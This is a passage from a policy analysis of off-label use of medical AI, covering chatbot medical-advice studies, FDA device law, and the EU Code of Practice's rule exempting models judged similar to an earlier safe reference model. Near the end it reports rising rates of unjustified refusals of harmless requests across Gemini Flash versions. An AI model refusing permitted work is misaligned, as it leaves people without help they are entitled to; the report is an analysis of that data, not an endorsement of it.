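Scan-reading models have had a similar problem. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 models that researchers had tested both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. Accuracy was lower on the outside data for 70 of them, including 42 that fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 that fell by at least 0.10.

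Kim concludes that internal testing is almost always insufficient to predict performance in practice. The review supports a more limited conclusion, since about half the models lost less than 0.05 or nothing, but a hospital cannot know beforehand which half its model belongs to. The review covers research models from before 2022, so its percentages are not failure rates for products on sale in 2026. The sepsis results show, however, that performance still varies from one hospital to another. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, found that only 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data.

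### Two kinds of support for a new use

In *Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence Models in Healthcare* (2024), Meera Krishnamoorthy, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens distinguish two ways to support using a model outside its approved purpose. Empirical support comes from testing the model on enough cases of the new use to measure how well it works. Mechanistic support comes from understanding how the model reaches its answers and using that to judge whether the differences between the two uses matter.

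Kim illustrates mechanistic support with a catheter, a thin tube that doctors run through an arm vein. Doctors can compare its width and flow rate with the needs of another site in the body. The stimulant Adderall shows the limits of such reasoning. The FDA approved it for attention deficit disorder, and only testing in people revealed that it also suppresses appetite. One doctor later prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss.

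Most modern medical AI is more like the drug. A neural network's answer depends on millions of numbers that no one can translate into a list of reasons, so no one can check whether those reasons still apply in a new hospital or to a new question. For example, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and found that a network could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in another's, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. Its accuracy would then drop at a new hospital.

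The original Epic model was hard to evaluate mainly because it was proprietary, and few outsiders could examine it. The model itself was a weighted sum of patient data, with antibiotic orders as one input. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that its score would rise after a doctor had already suspected infection. COMPAS may be equally simple, but Northpointe's secrecy also makes it hard to examine. Disclosure would give users mechanistic evidence about such tools, though it would help much less with a neural network.

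Understanding the mechanism is also not enough on its own, as the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide showed.

### The case against a ban

If few models have mechanistic support and many new uses have no empirical support, regulators could forbid off-label AI. Whitney and colleagues, writing about medical imaging, accept that use outside the tested task or population can be medically and ethically problematic, but argue that a complete ban would forfeit benefits. Children are the clearest example, because a ban would deny them any software tested only on adults, even at hospitals with no specialist to read their scans. Whitney and colleagues want developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for deciding in advance which uses are acceptable.

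Health workers also disagree about using AI beyond its designed purpose. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents feared that limiting AI to that purpose would stifle innovation, and one compared off-label AI use to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others thought only the designed use was likely to have been tested for safety. Even supporters of flexibility regarded off-label use as risky, and one suggested requiring ethical approval.

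Kim recognises the value of off-label use but sees a danger particular to AI. Drug trials establish safe doses, which partly protect patients who take the drug for something else, and AI has no equivalent. Kim suggests letting the FDA refuse 510(k) clearance over uses the manufacturer has not proposed, when the software can plainly do more than its stated purpose. This would address the problem with stroke alerts before the software is sold, but it could also keep useful triage software off the market because some doctors might misuse it.

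Software allows a safer kind of trial than drugs do. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both ran the sepsis model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, so its errors could not affect anyone's care. A hospital could test a model on children this way before using it to treat them. Silent tests cannot show how doctors would respond to the scores, which is the main uncertainty with the stroke alerts.

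A ban would also not have applied to the sepsis model, because hospitals were using it for the purpose and on the kind of patients Epic had intended.

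## General-purpose chatbots used for medical advice

The stroke alerts and COMPAS each had a stated purpose, so it was clear when people went beyond it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no such specific purpose. They run on large language models, general-purpose AI models that have learned from vast amounts of text to reply to almost any request, and people ask them about recipes, contracts and chest pain. Millions of people now use them for medical advice, though no regulator has authorised them for any medical use.

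### Terms of use in place of a label

The word "off-label" fits this use only loosely, because a chatbot has no label. A drug prescribed off-label still has a label that the FDA has checked, while a chatbot has only terms of use and disclaimers, which the company writes itself and can change at any time. In its terms, OpenAI warns users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, but it gives no error rate and doesn't identify any group of patients for whom the answers are less reliable. The person asking is also usually the patient, so no doctor reviews the advice before the patient decides what to do.

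Disclaimers in chatbots' answers to medical questions have become rare. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) put the same medical questions to models that several companies released between 2022 and 2025. Warnings, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor, appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

Chatbot companies have started to offer health products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to users' medical records and fitness apps, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a tool that can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". OpenAI states that the product supports medical care without replacing it and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The same month, Anthropic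 let paying US subscribers connect Claude to their lab results and health records. In March, Microsoft announced Copilot Health with a similar disclaimer to OpenAI's.

The claims and the disclaimers are hard to reconcile. Software that tells someone with stomach pain how soon to see a doctor has to estimate how likely the pain is to have a dangerous cause, which is a large part of making a diagnosis.

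### How many people ask

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Of these, 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. Around the launch of its health product, OpenAI said ChatGPT received more than 230 million health questions a week worldwide. AAP's *Not a real doctor* also reports this figure.

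Nearly all the users in the Pew survey found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence that it was accurate, because a person who gets a wrong but reassuring answer may never learn it was wrong.

### What exam scores and HealthBench measure

Developers first demonstrated their models' medical ability with questions from licensing exams, and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes the latest scores as near-perfect. A typical question is multiple-choice and gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in one paragraph. A high score is good evidence that the model has medical knowledge. But the question writer has already selected the relevant facts, and a real patient may not know which facts are relevant.

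OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) comes closer to a consultation. It consists of 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second model marks it. For example, a reply might earn ten points for advising emergency care and five for asking about medication, and lose eight for recommending a harmful drug. A reply that only advises emergency care would score 10 out of 15, or 67%. OpenAI's best model at the time of release averaged 60%, and GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, averaged 32%.

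HealthBench tests whether a reply contains what doctors think it should. The conversation up to that point is fixed, and no user has to read the reply, understand it and decide what to do.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested that last step in the first randomised study of its kind, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

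The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, people in the control group could use any source and were to act as if they had encountered the problem at home. Most of them used a search engine.

The team also gave each scenario directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to Digital Health Insights, the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users, which implies that it did so in nearly half of cases. The two groups chose the right action about equally often, in less than half of cases.

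The models alone named the illness correctly 95% of the time, and their users 34%. Deciding what to do matters more to a patient, and there the models alone were right only about 56% of the time and their users about 44%. Better communication could have closed this smaller gap, but the advice would still often have been wrong.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from the users. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the scenario described gallstones. Other mistakes came from the models. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that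 it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told that person to go to hospital. It advised the other, who called the headache terrible, to rest in a dark room.

Often the chatbot named the right condition during the conversation, but the user left it out of the final answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that replies tended to mix good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. An exam score for the same reply would depend only on whether it included the right condition.

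Bean's team also found that two cheaper tests, scoring the models on exam questions and having another language model play the patient, did not predict the result. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, concluded that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

The trial has two main limits. Participants acted out a script, whereas someone who is really ill can answer a follow-up question by noticing where it hurts. The companies have also since replaced all three models. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are much better on health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

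### Whether newer models ask first

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues directly tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ask patients questions (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). They wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

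In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Many of these replies also contained good questions, but a patient who feels terrible may stop reading at the advice about bland food. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication. After Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask first and advise later, no run gave advice before the patient had answered, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication at the start.

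The study is small and used deliberately hard cases. Reassuringly, once a patient stated a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, the models objected in eight of nine runs even without the instruction. A line of hidden text can evidently change how a chatbot handles patients, so developers could fix part of the problem with little effort, or undo the fix without users noticing.

### ChatGPT Health and the missing emergencies

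Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the first independent test of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. Each answer had to give one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. For clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, rather than going to the emergency department, in 52% of its answers.

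That widely reported figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of a diabetic emergency in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 answers. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but not those where the danger lies in how fast the patient is getting worse.

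Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that the test itself had caused much of the error. The model had to pick a letter, was not allowed to ask questions and was told to use only the information in the message. In a similar asthma case of their own, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 answers when it could write freely. They then gave the original 60 cases to six newer models in several formats.

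| Format | Answers at an acceptable urgency, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the models still did poorly when they could answer freely. But every free answer marked as too low had recommended same-day care, which the markers had to classify as "24 to 48 hours", and 60% of the free answers advised seeking more urgent care if the patient checked something and found it abnormal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. Their results mean that 52% can't be used as the product's failure rate, but they don't show that its asthma answers are safe, since a patient whose inhaler has failed four times may need care before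 the evening.

The answer format is less likely to explain another of Ramaswamy's findings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user is at risk of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 answers for one man with suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message.

### Two trials with better results

Google has run the most encouraging studies with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE is built on Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra medical training. It asked about symptoms in stages and then suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list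 included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's own doctors and nurses, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The conditions were much safer than at home. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, a doctor corrected any errors right after the chat, and every patient had an appointment. The study also had no comparison group. The clinicians saw AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced the diagnosis later counted as correct.

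*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to a plain chatbot or to one that used the same model with instructions to prepare them step by step for a doctor's appointment. The analysis covered 802 people. Of those who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the structured version and 57.0% after the plain one. Doctors who reviewed a sample of conversations rated the structured version as more thorough and the two as similarly safe.

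Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either version works better than a list of questions on paper. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey. Patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings, so how well prepared a patient feels is a poor guide to the quality of the help.

Neither trial contradicts Bean's, because in both, developers had built the questioning into the system, and in the Boston trial a clinician made the final decision. People who type symptoms into an ordinary chatbot have no built-in questioning and no clinician to make the final decision.

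### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent from the company's claims, its advertising and the circumstances of sale. A disclaimer counts as evidence but is not conclusive. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims can therefore argue strongly that the chatbot is not a medical device, even if the company knows that millions of people ask it about symptoms.

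Congress exempted some health software in 2016. One exemption covers products for general wellness, such as sleep or fitness apps. Another covers decision support for health professionals, if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently check the basis of each recommendation. This second exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support software and wellness products. Decision support software may now offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, whereas the FDA had previously expected a list of options. Some wearables may now estimate measures such as blood pressure without FDA review, as long as the maker does not offer them for diagnosing or managing disease. Neither document sets out a test for a general chatbot that a patient asks about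 chest pain. Such a product stays outside device regulation only if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis, so the wording of ChatGPT Health's disclaimer matters.

Gary Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, showed that instructing a chatbot to stay within the FDA's rules for exempt decision support does not reliably keep it there. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 this instruction and then described patients. Both models complied for preventive care. For emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama 3's were of the kind that the FDA regulates, such as a specific instruction in a situation too urgent for anyone to check the reasoning. Some of the treatments they suggested to bystanders were suitable only for trained staff. Both models are now old, but newer ones have more medical knowledge, so there is little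 reason to expect them to produce less of this output when a user asks for it.

The intended-use test works for a hip implant because the company's claim limits what surgeons are likely to do with it. A chatbot user can get a diagnosis by typing a sentence, without the company changing the product or making any medical claim about it.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has met twice to discuss generative AI, software that produces new text or images. Both discussions concerned products that a company openly offers for medical use. At the first meeting, in November 2024, an FDA official presented the agency's position in Paulsen (2024), *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*. Generative AI may raise new questions of safety and effectiveness, so a maker may need the De Novo route instead of clearance by comparison, and the FDA may require the maker to monitor the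 product after sale. Changes the agency approves in advance must stay within the device's intended use, which is difficult for a general model because each update may bring new abilities. In November 2025 the committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot for treating depression, including what further evidence its maker should have to provide before selling it without a prescription.

Rules on drug promotion fit chatbots badly too. In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet 14,300 questions about 35 medicines and found off-label recommendations in 15.4% of the answers. Each question concerned a known off-label use, so the rate in ordinary conversation is probably lower. He calls such answers promotion and suggests filtering them out. But Warner-Lambert's off-label promotion of gabapentin was illegal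 because the company was selling the drug, and a chatbot's developer has no drug to sell. Before 2014, a strict filter would also have kept parents from learning about propranolol for haemangiomas, although doctors already had good reason to use it.

### Cost, access and having no one else to ask

Many people ask a chatbot because the alternative is expensive or slow. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults had used one because it was cheap or free, and 18% had used one to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey in which 27% of recent users had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to. For these people, it is fair to compare a chatbot with guessing or searching the web. People do not judge urgency well by themselves. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker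 with historical triage-related adverse events* cites studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time.

Bean's trial made roughly that comparison, and the chatbots did not help. The case for them now rests on newer models, which chose an acceptable level of urgency about four times in five on Fraile Navarro's written cases. If the models kept half of that advantage with real users, it would be worth having for someone with no doctor, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

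Poor access to care also only partly explains who uses chatbots. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults use them for health. More than half of the users in the Gallup survey turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. The same advice can help some users and harm others. A chatbot that correctly sends half of all emergencies to hospital helps people who would otherwise have gone less often, and harms people who would have phoned a doctor and got the right answer.

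Only a study that follows people with real symptoms could measure the balance of benefits and harms. The obvious people to recruit are the 15% of Americans who use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of chatbots for symptom assessment and self-care, and the evidence on whether people follow the advice came largely from what participants said they would do.

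## The EU rule for AI models judged similar to an earlier safe model

No regulator has authorised ChatGPT or its rivals for medical use, but the European Union does regulate the models they run on. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to comply. Under the code, a developer may do less to comply if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model has the same role as the predicate device in 510(k) clearance.

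### Who the Code applies to

The similarity rule appears in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The EU AI Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong incentive to sign because EU regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act.

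The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, few of them among the most advanced. The similarity rule could reduce the work required for the rest.

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

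A signatory must put each new model through a full assessment before release. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, which always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It tests and analyses each risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

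### What may serve as a reference

A company chooses a reference for each systemic risk separately, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Appendix 2.1 of the Code sets three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
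2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition resembles the American treatment of devices sold before 1976, because it allows older models that nobody has fully assessed to serve as references. For example, Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". If GPT-4.1 was large enough for the chapter to cover, OpenAI could in principle use it as a reference. The third condition is a weak safeguard here, since a company that has not looked for a problem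 may have no grounds to suspect one.

However, old models are less useful as references than old devices are as predicates. DePuy could cite older hips for a hip of a quite different design, but an AI developer can cite a 2025 model only for a new model that is no more capable. The exemption for older models therefore helps with small, cheap models but not with a company's most capable models.

### The three tests of similarity

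Appendix 2.2 then compares the new model with the reference. Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model that runs only on its own servers and now wants to release a smaller one.

The company first checks whether the smaller model creates any materially different way to cause harm. If users can download it and run it on their own computers, the company can no longer block someone using it to plan a cyberattack. That is a new scenario, so the comparison fails even if the smaller model is less capable.

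The company next runs light benchmarks (quick standard tests) of abilities relevant to the risk. The smaller model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

Finally, the company must know of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher. It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge.

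These benchmarks are a limited check. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public collection of test results on the Code's four main risks and states that the collection is not meant to certify any model as safe or compliant. Its known gaps in coverage are published because readers can easily read too much into a total score.

Careless testing may make a new hip fail, but it may also help an AI model pass, because a company that misses some of the model's abilities will get a low score. The Code partly guards against this by making companies run the benchmarks under its ordinary testing rules, which require the best available techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

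### What the company is spared

The Code waives four duties for a similar model:

- testing by independent outside evaluators before release
- free access for outside evaluators after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards
- an updated Model Report every six months, which applies only to a company's most capable models, and which the Code waives only if the model passes the comparison for every identified risk
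- publication of a summary of the Model Report

The company must still assess the model itself and send a Model Report justifying both the choice of reference model and the claim of similarity. The Code contains no general exemption from the company's own tests.

The most important check the waiver removes is outside testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with better access would miss fewer dangerous abilities and exaggerate fewer. But it reports that companies usually give evaluators limited access, information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that evaluators may soften their findings for fear of losing access to the next model. Outside testing is therefore often a weaker check in practice than in theory.

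The Code also excuses a company from outside testing if it searches properly for a qualified evaluator and finds none, but the company must then account for the resulting uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that relies on similarity has no such duty, presumably because the reference model is supposed to supply the missing confidence. However, a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside test either.

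CSET says the limits on publication significantly reduce public scrutiny. Kim and Innolitics could trace chains of medical AI devices because the FDA publishes a summary of many clearances. Under the Code, the company does not have to publish even a summary of the report that justifies the comparison.

### The rule beside 510(k)

| | 510(k) clearance | The Code's similarity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reference | Any eligible device lawfully on the market, including one cleared by comparison | A model on the market before 10 July 2025, or one with a completed full assessment |
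| Whose product | Often a competitor's | Usually the company's own |
| Use | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| Performance | As safe and effective as the predicate | Risk benchmarks no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin |
| Technology | May differ if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness | No known difference that could materially raise the risk |
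| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
| What it avoids | Premarket approval or De Novo review | Outside testing, regular updates and publication |
| If the reference proves unsafe | Existing clearances stand, and a recalled device can often still serve as a predicate | The company has six months to find another reference or lose the exemptions |

The Code is stricter than 510(k) about which comparisons are acceptable, but it lets the company itself judge whether its model is similar enough. The company has until the day of release to give the AI Office its report. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and the full one up to 15 business days later.

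The Code's wording also seems to allow a different reference model for each risk, which raises a problem also seen with the DePuy hip. A new model might match one earlier model in hacking and another in working without supervision. Neither comparison would show what happens when one model has both abilities, although a company that recognised this danger would have to count it under the third test.

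### Whether a similar model can become a reference

Under 510(k), a device can be cleared by comparison with a device that was itself cleared by comparison. The Code appears to allow only one such step, because a model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. If a reference loses its status, the company may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. That wording implies that the model had not completed the full assessment, so it could not have been a reference itself.

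However, the Code does not expressly forbid it. A company could argue that it had completed every step that applied to its model, because the Code allows exceptions to its outside testing requirement. A model for which no evaluator was available can presumably still become a reference, so the company could argue that a model exempt for another reason can too. The Code's introduction says to interpret its terms according to the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading. The Commission could settle the point with brief guidance.

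### How two points at a time add up

In an invented example, a company fully assesses Model A, which scores 50 out of 100 on a cyberattack benchmark. Each later model scores two points more than the one before, and the company treats any rise of up to three points as negligible.

| Model | Score | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Full assessment | Full assessment |
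| B | 52 | +2, exempt | +2, exempt |
| C | 54 | +2, exempt | +4, full assessment |
| D | 56 | +2, exempt | +2, exempt |
| E | 58 | +2, exempt | +4, full assessment |
| F | 60 | +2, exempt | +2, exempt |

If similar models can become references, each new model can be compared with the one before it. In the example, the tenth model after A scores 70, and the company has never repeated the full assessment. If each model gains g points and the margin is m, the total gain after n models is n × g, which can grow without limit as long as g is no larger than m. If only a fully assessed model can be a reference, models can gain at most m points before another full assessment is required. The company in the example would then have to assess every second model in full.

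A fixed reference does not remove the danger completely. Suppose models begin to give attackers serious help at a score of 59. Model E passes its full assessment at 58, and model F, which scores 60, is exempt because it is judged similar to E. If the company had required a margin of at least two points below 59, E would not have passed and could not have served as F's reference. The Code requires a safety margin in each full assessment, partly to allow for later gains in ability, but companies choose its size.

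A company could also exempt a large improvement by treating "not statistically significant" as "negligible". On a benchmark of 200 questions of which each model answers about half correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 10 points. Measuring the difference to within two points would take roughly 4,800 questions, or fewer if both models answered the same ones. The Code requires a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain, which should rule out this reading, but it gives no number.

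Some developers may prefer a fixed reference point. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes the Code's similarity exemptions. Another METR template, for developers well behind the leaders, gives the best models of early 2024 as an example of a reference point. A developer may use less thorough tests while its models score substantially below that level, and must switch to thorough ones afterwards. A fixed reference point eventually stops being useful because nearly every new model exceeds it.

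### When a reference loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was not safe, the company has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements for the model that relied on it. This goes further than American device law, under which recalling a predicate device does not by itself reopen the clearances based on it.

However, a company could replace a suspect model several times before the six-month deadline. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google published the documents for three successive versions of its Gemini Flash model on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026.

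Other parts of the Code may require faster action. The listed reasons to update a Model Report within a reasonable time include a serious incident involving a similar model. A company must also restrict or withdraw a model, as necessary, if it finds the risk unacceptable. But both measures depend on the company recognising the problem.

### Google's comparisons between Gemini models

No signatory is publicly known to have used the similarity rule. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office and need not publish a summary.

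Google, a signatory, has published similar comparisons under its own safety policy, though its model cards, the documents that describe each model, do not tie them to the Code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was the less capable of the two, which is the easiest kind of comparison to defend.

The comparison in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) is harder to defend. Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, added further cyber tests, and concluded that 3.6 Flash had no material gains in the areas its safety policy covers, which include AI research. The card reports that 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, while 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On a long software-engineering test, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. Under the Code, a model's ability to build or improve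 other AI models is part of the risk of losing control, so a company that treated MLE-Bench as relevant could hardly call a 21-point gap negligible.

Google's conclusion still seems to have been right by its own standards. Three weeks later, Google fully assessed the next version, which outperformed 3.6 Flash on most tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that this model reached the warning levels for cyberattacks and weapons, but not the critical levels above them. It did not reach even the warning level for speeding up AI research.

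Gemini 3.7 Flash then became the reference for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material gains over 3.7 Flash in the areas the company's policy covers, and concludes that the new model is unlikely to reach any critical level. The comparison is only one step removed from a full assessment. But the reference had already reached two warning levels, so a smaller unnoticed gain could take the new model to a critical level.

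The cards also show small changes adding up. Google compares each Flash model's everyday behaviour with that of the previous version. Unjustified refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, are an inconvenience rather than a systemic risk. Their rate rose by 0.25 points in 3.6 Flash, 0.84 in 3.7 and 1.1 in 3.8, and Google called it low each time. Google cautions that it keeps changing the tests, so the total increase of about 2.2 points is only a rough guide.

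Google might not need the Code's similarity rule for such updates. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which every version a developer makes from one large training run counts as the same model. A company does not have to repeat the parts of that model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The similarity rule matters most when a company trains a new model from scratch.

### When developers assess a model afresh

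Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares each new model version with the last one that had a full assessment, as in the right-hand column of the invented example. But Google has loosened its requirement for a new assessment. Under version 3.0 of the framework, a meaningful new ability or a material gain in performance was enough to require one. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Its staff must therefore judge how dangerous a gain might be before deciding whether to investigate it fully.

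Anthropic once used measures that left less to judgement. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company planned to check routinely whether six months had passed, or whether a measure of the computing that went into its models had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. Either would lead to a new assessment. A critic in the discussion objected to the word "routinely" and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Users find new ways to apply a model that has not changed, and a time limit catches the resulting danger, which comparison with a reference model can miss.

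All these rules apply when the model changes or time passes. In off-label prescribing, the drug stays the same and the use changes. The same happens when a company gives an unchanged model to more people. OpenAI adopted a rule for that situation in November 2026. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it reviews a model before moving it from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. The model's benchmark scores might be identical at all three stages, so comparing it with an earlier model would give no reason to review it again. But a few researchers in a closed setting, thousands of employees with access to company systems, and the public can do very different things with it.

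METR's template combines both approaches. It calls for light tests whenever the computing behind a model doubles, and before a company gives the model to new teams, equips it with new tools or uses it to run important internal operations. The Code covers wider use less directly, by requiring a company to update its Model Report if a material change in how people use the model undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk. This applies to similar models too. But the company has to notice the change and decide that it matters, whereas OpenAI's review is due before the wider use begins.

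## Where the comparison between medicine and AI holds and where it fails

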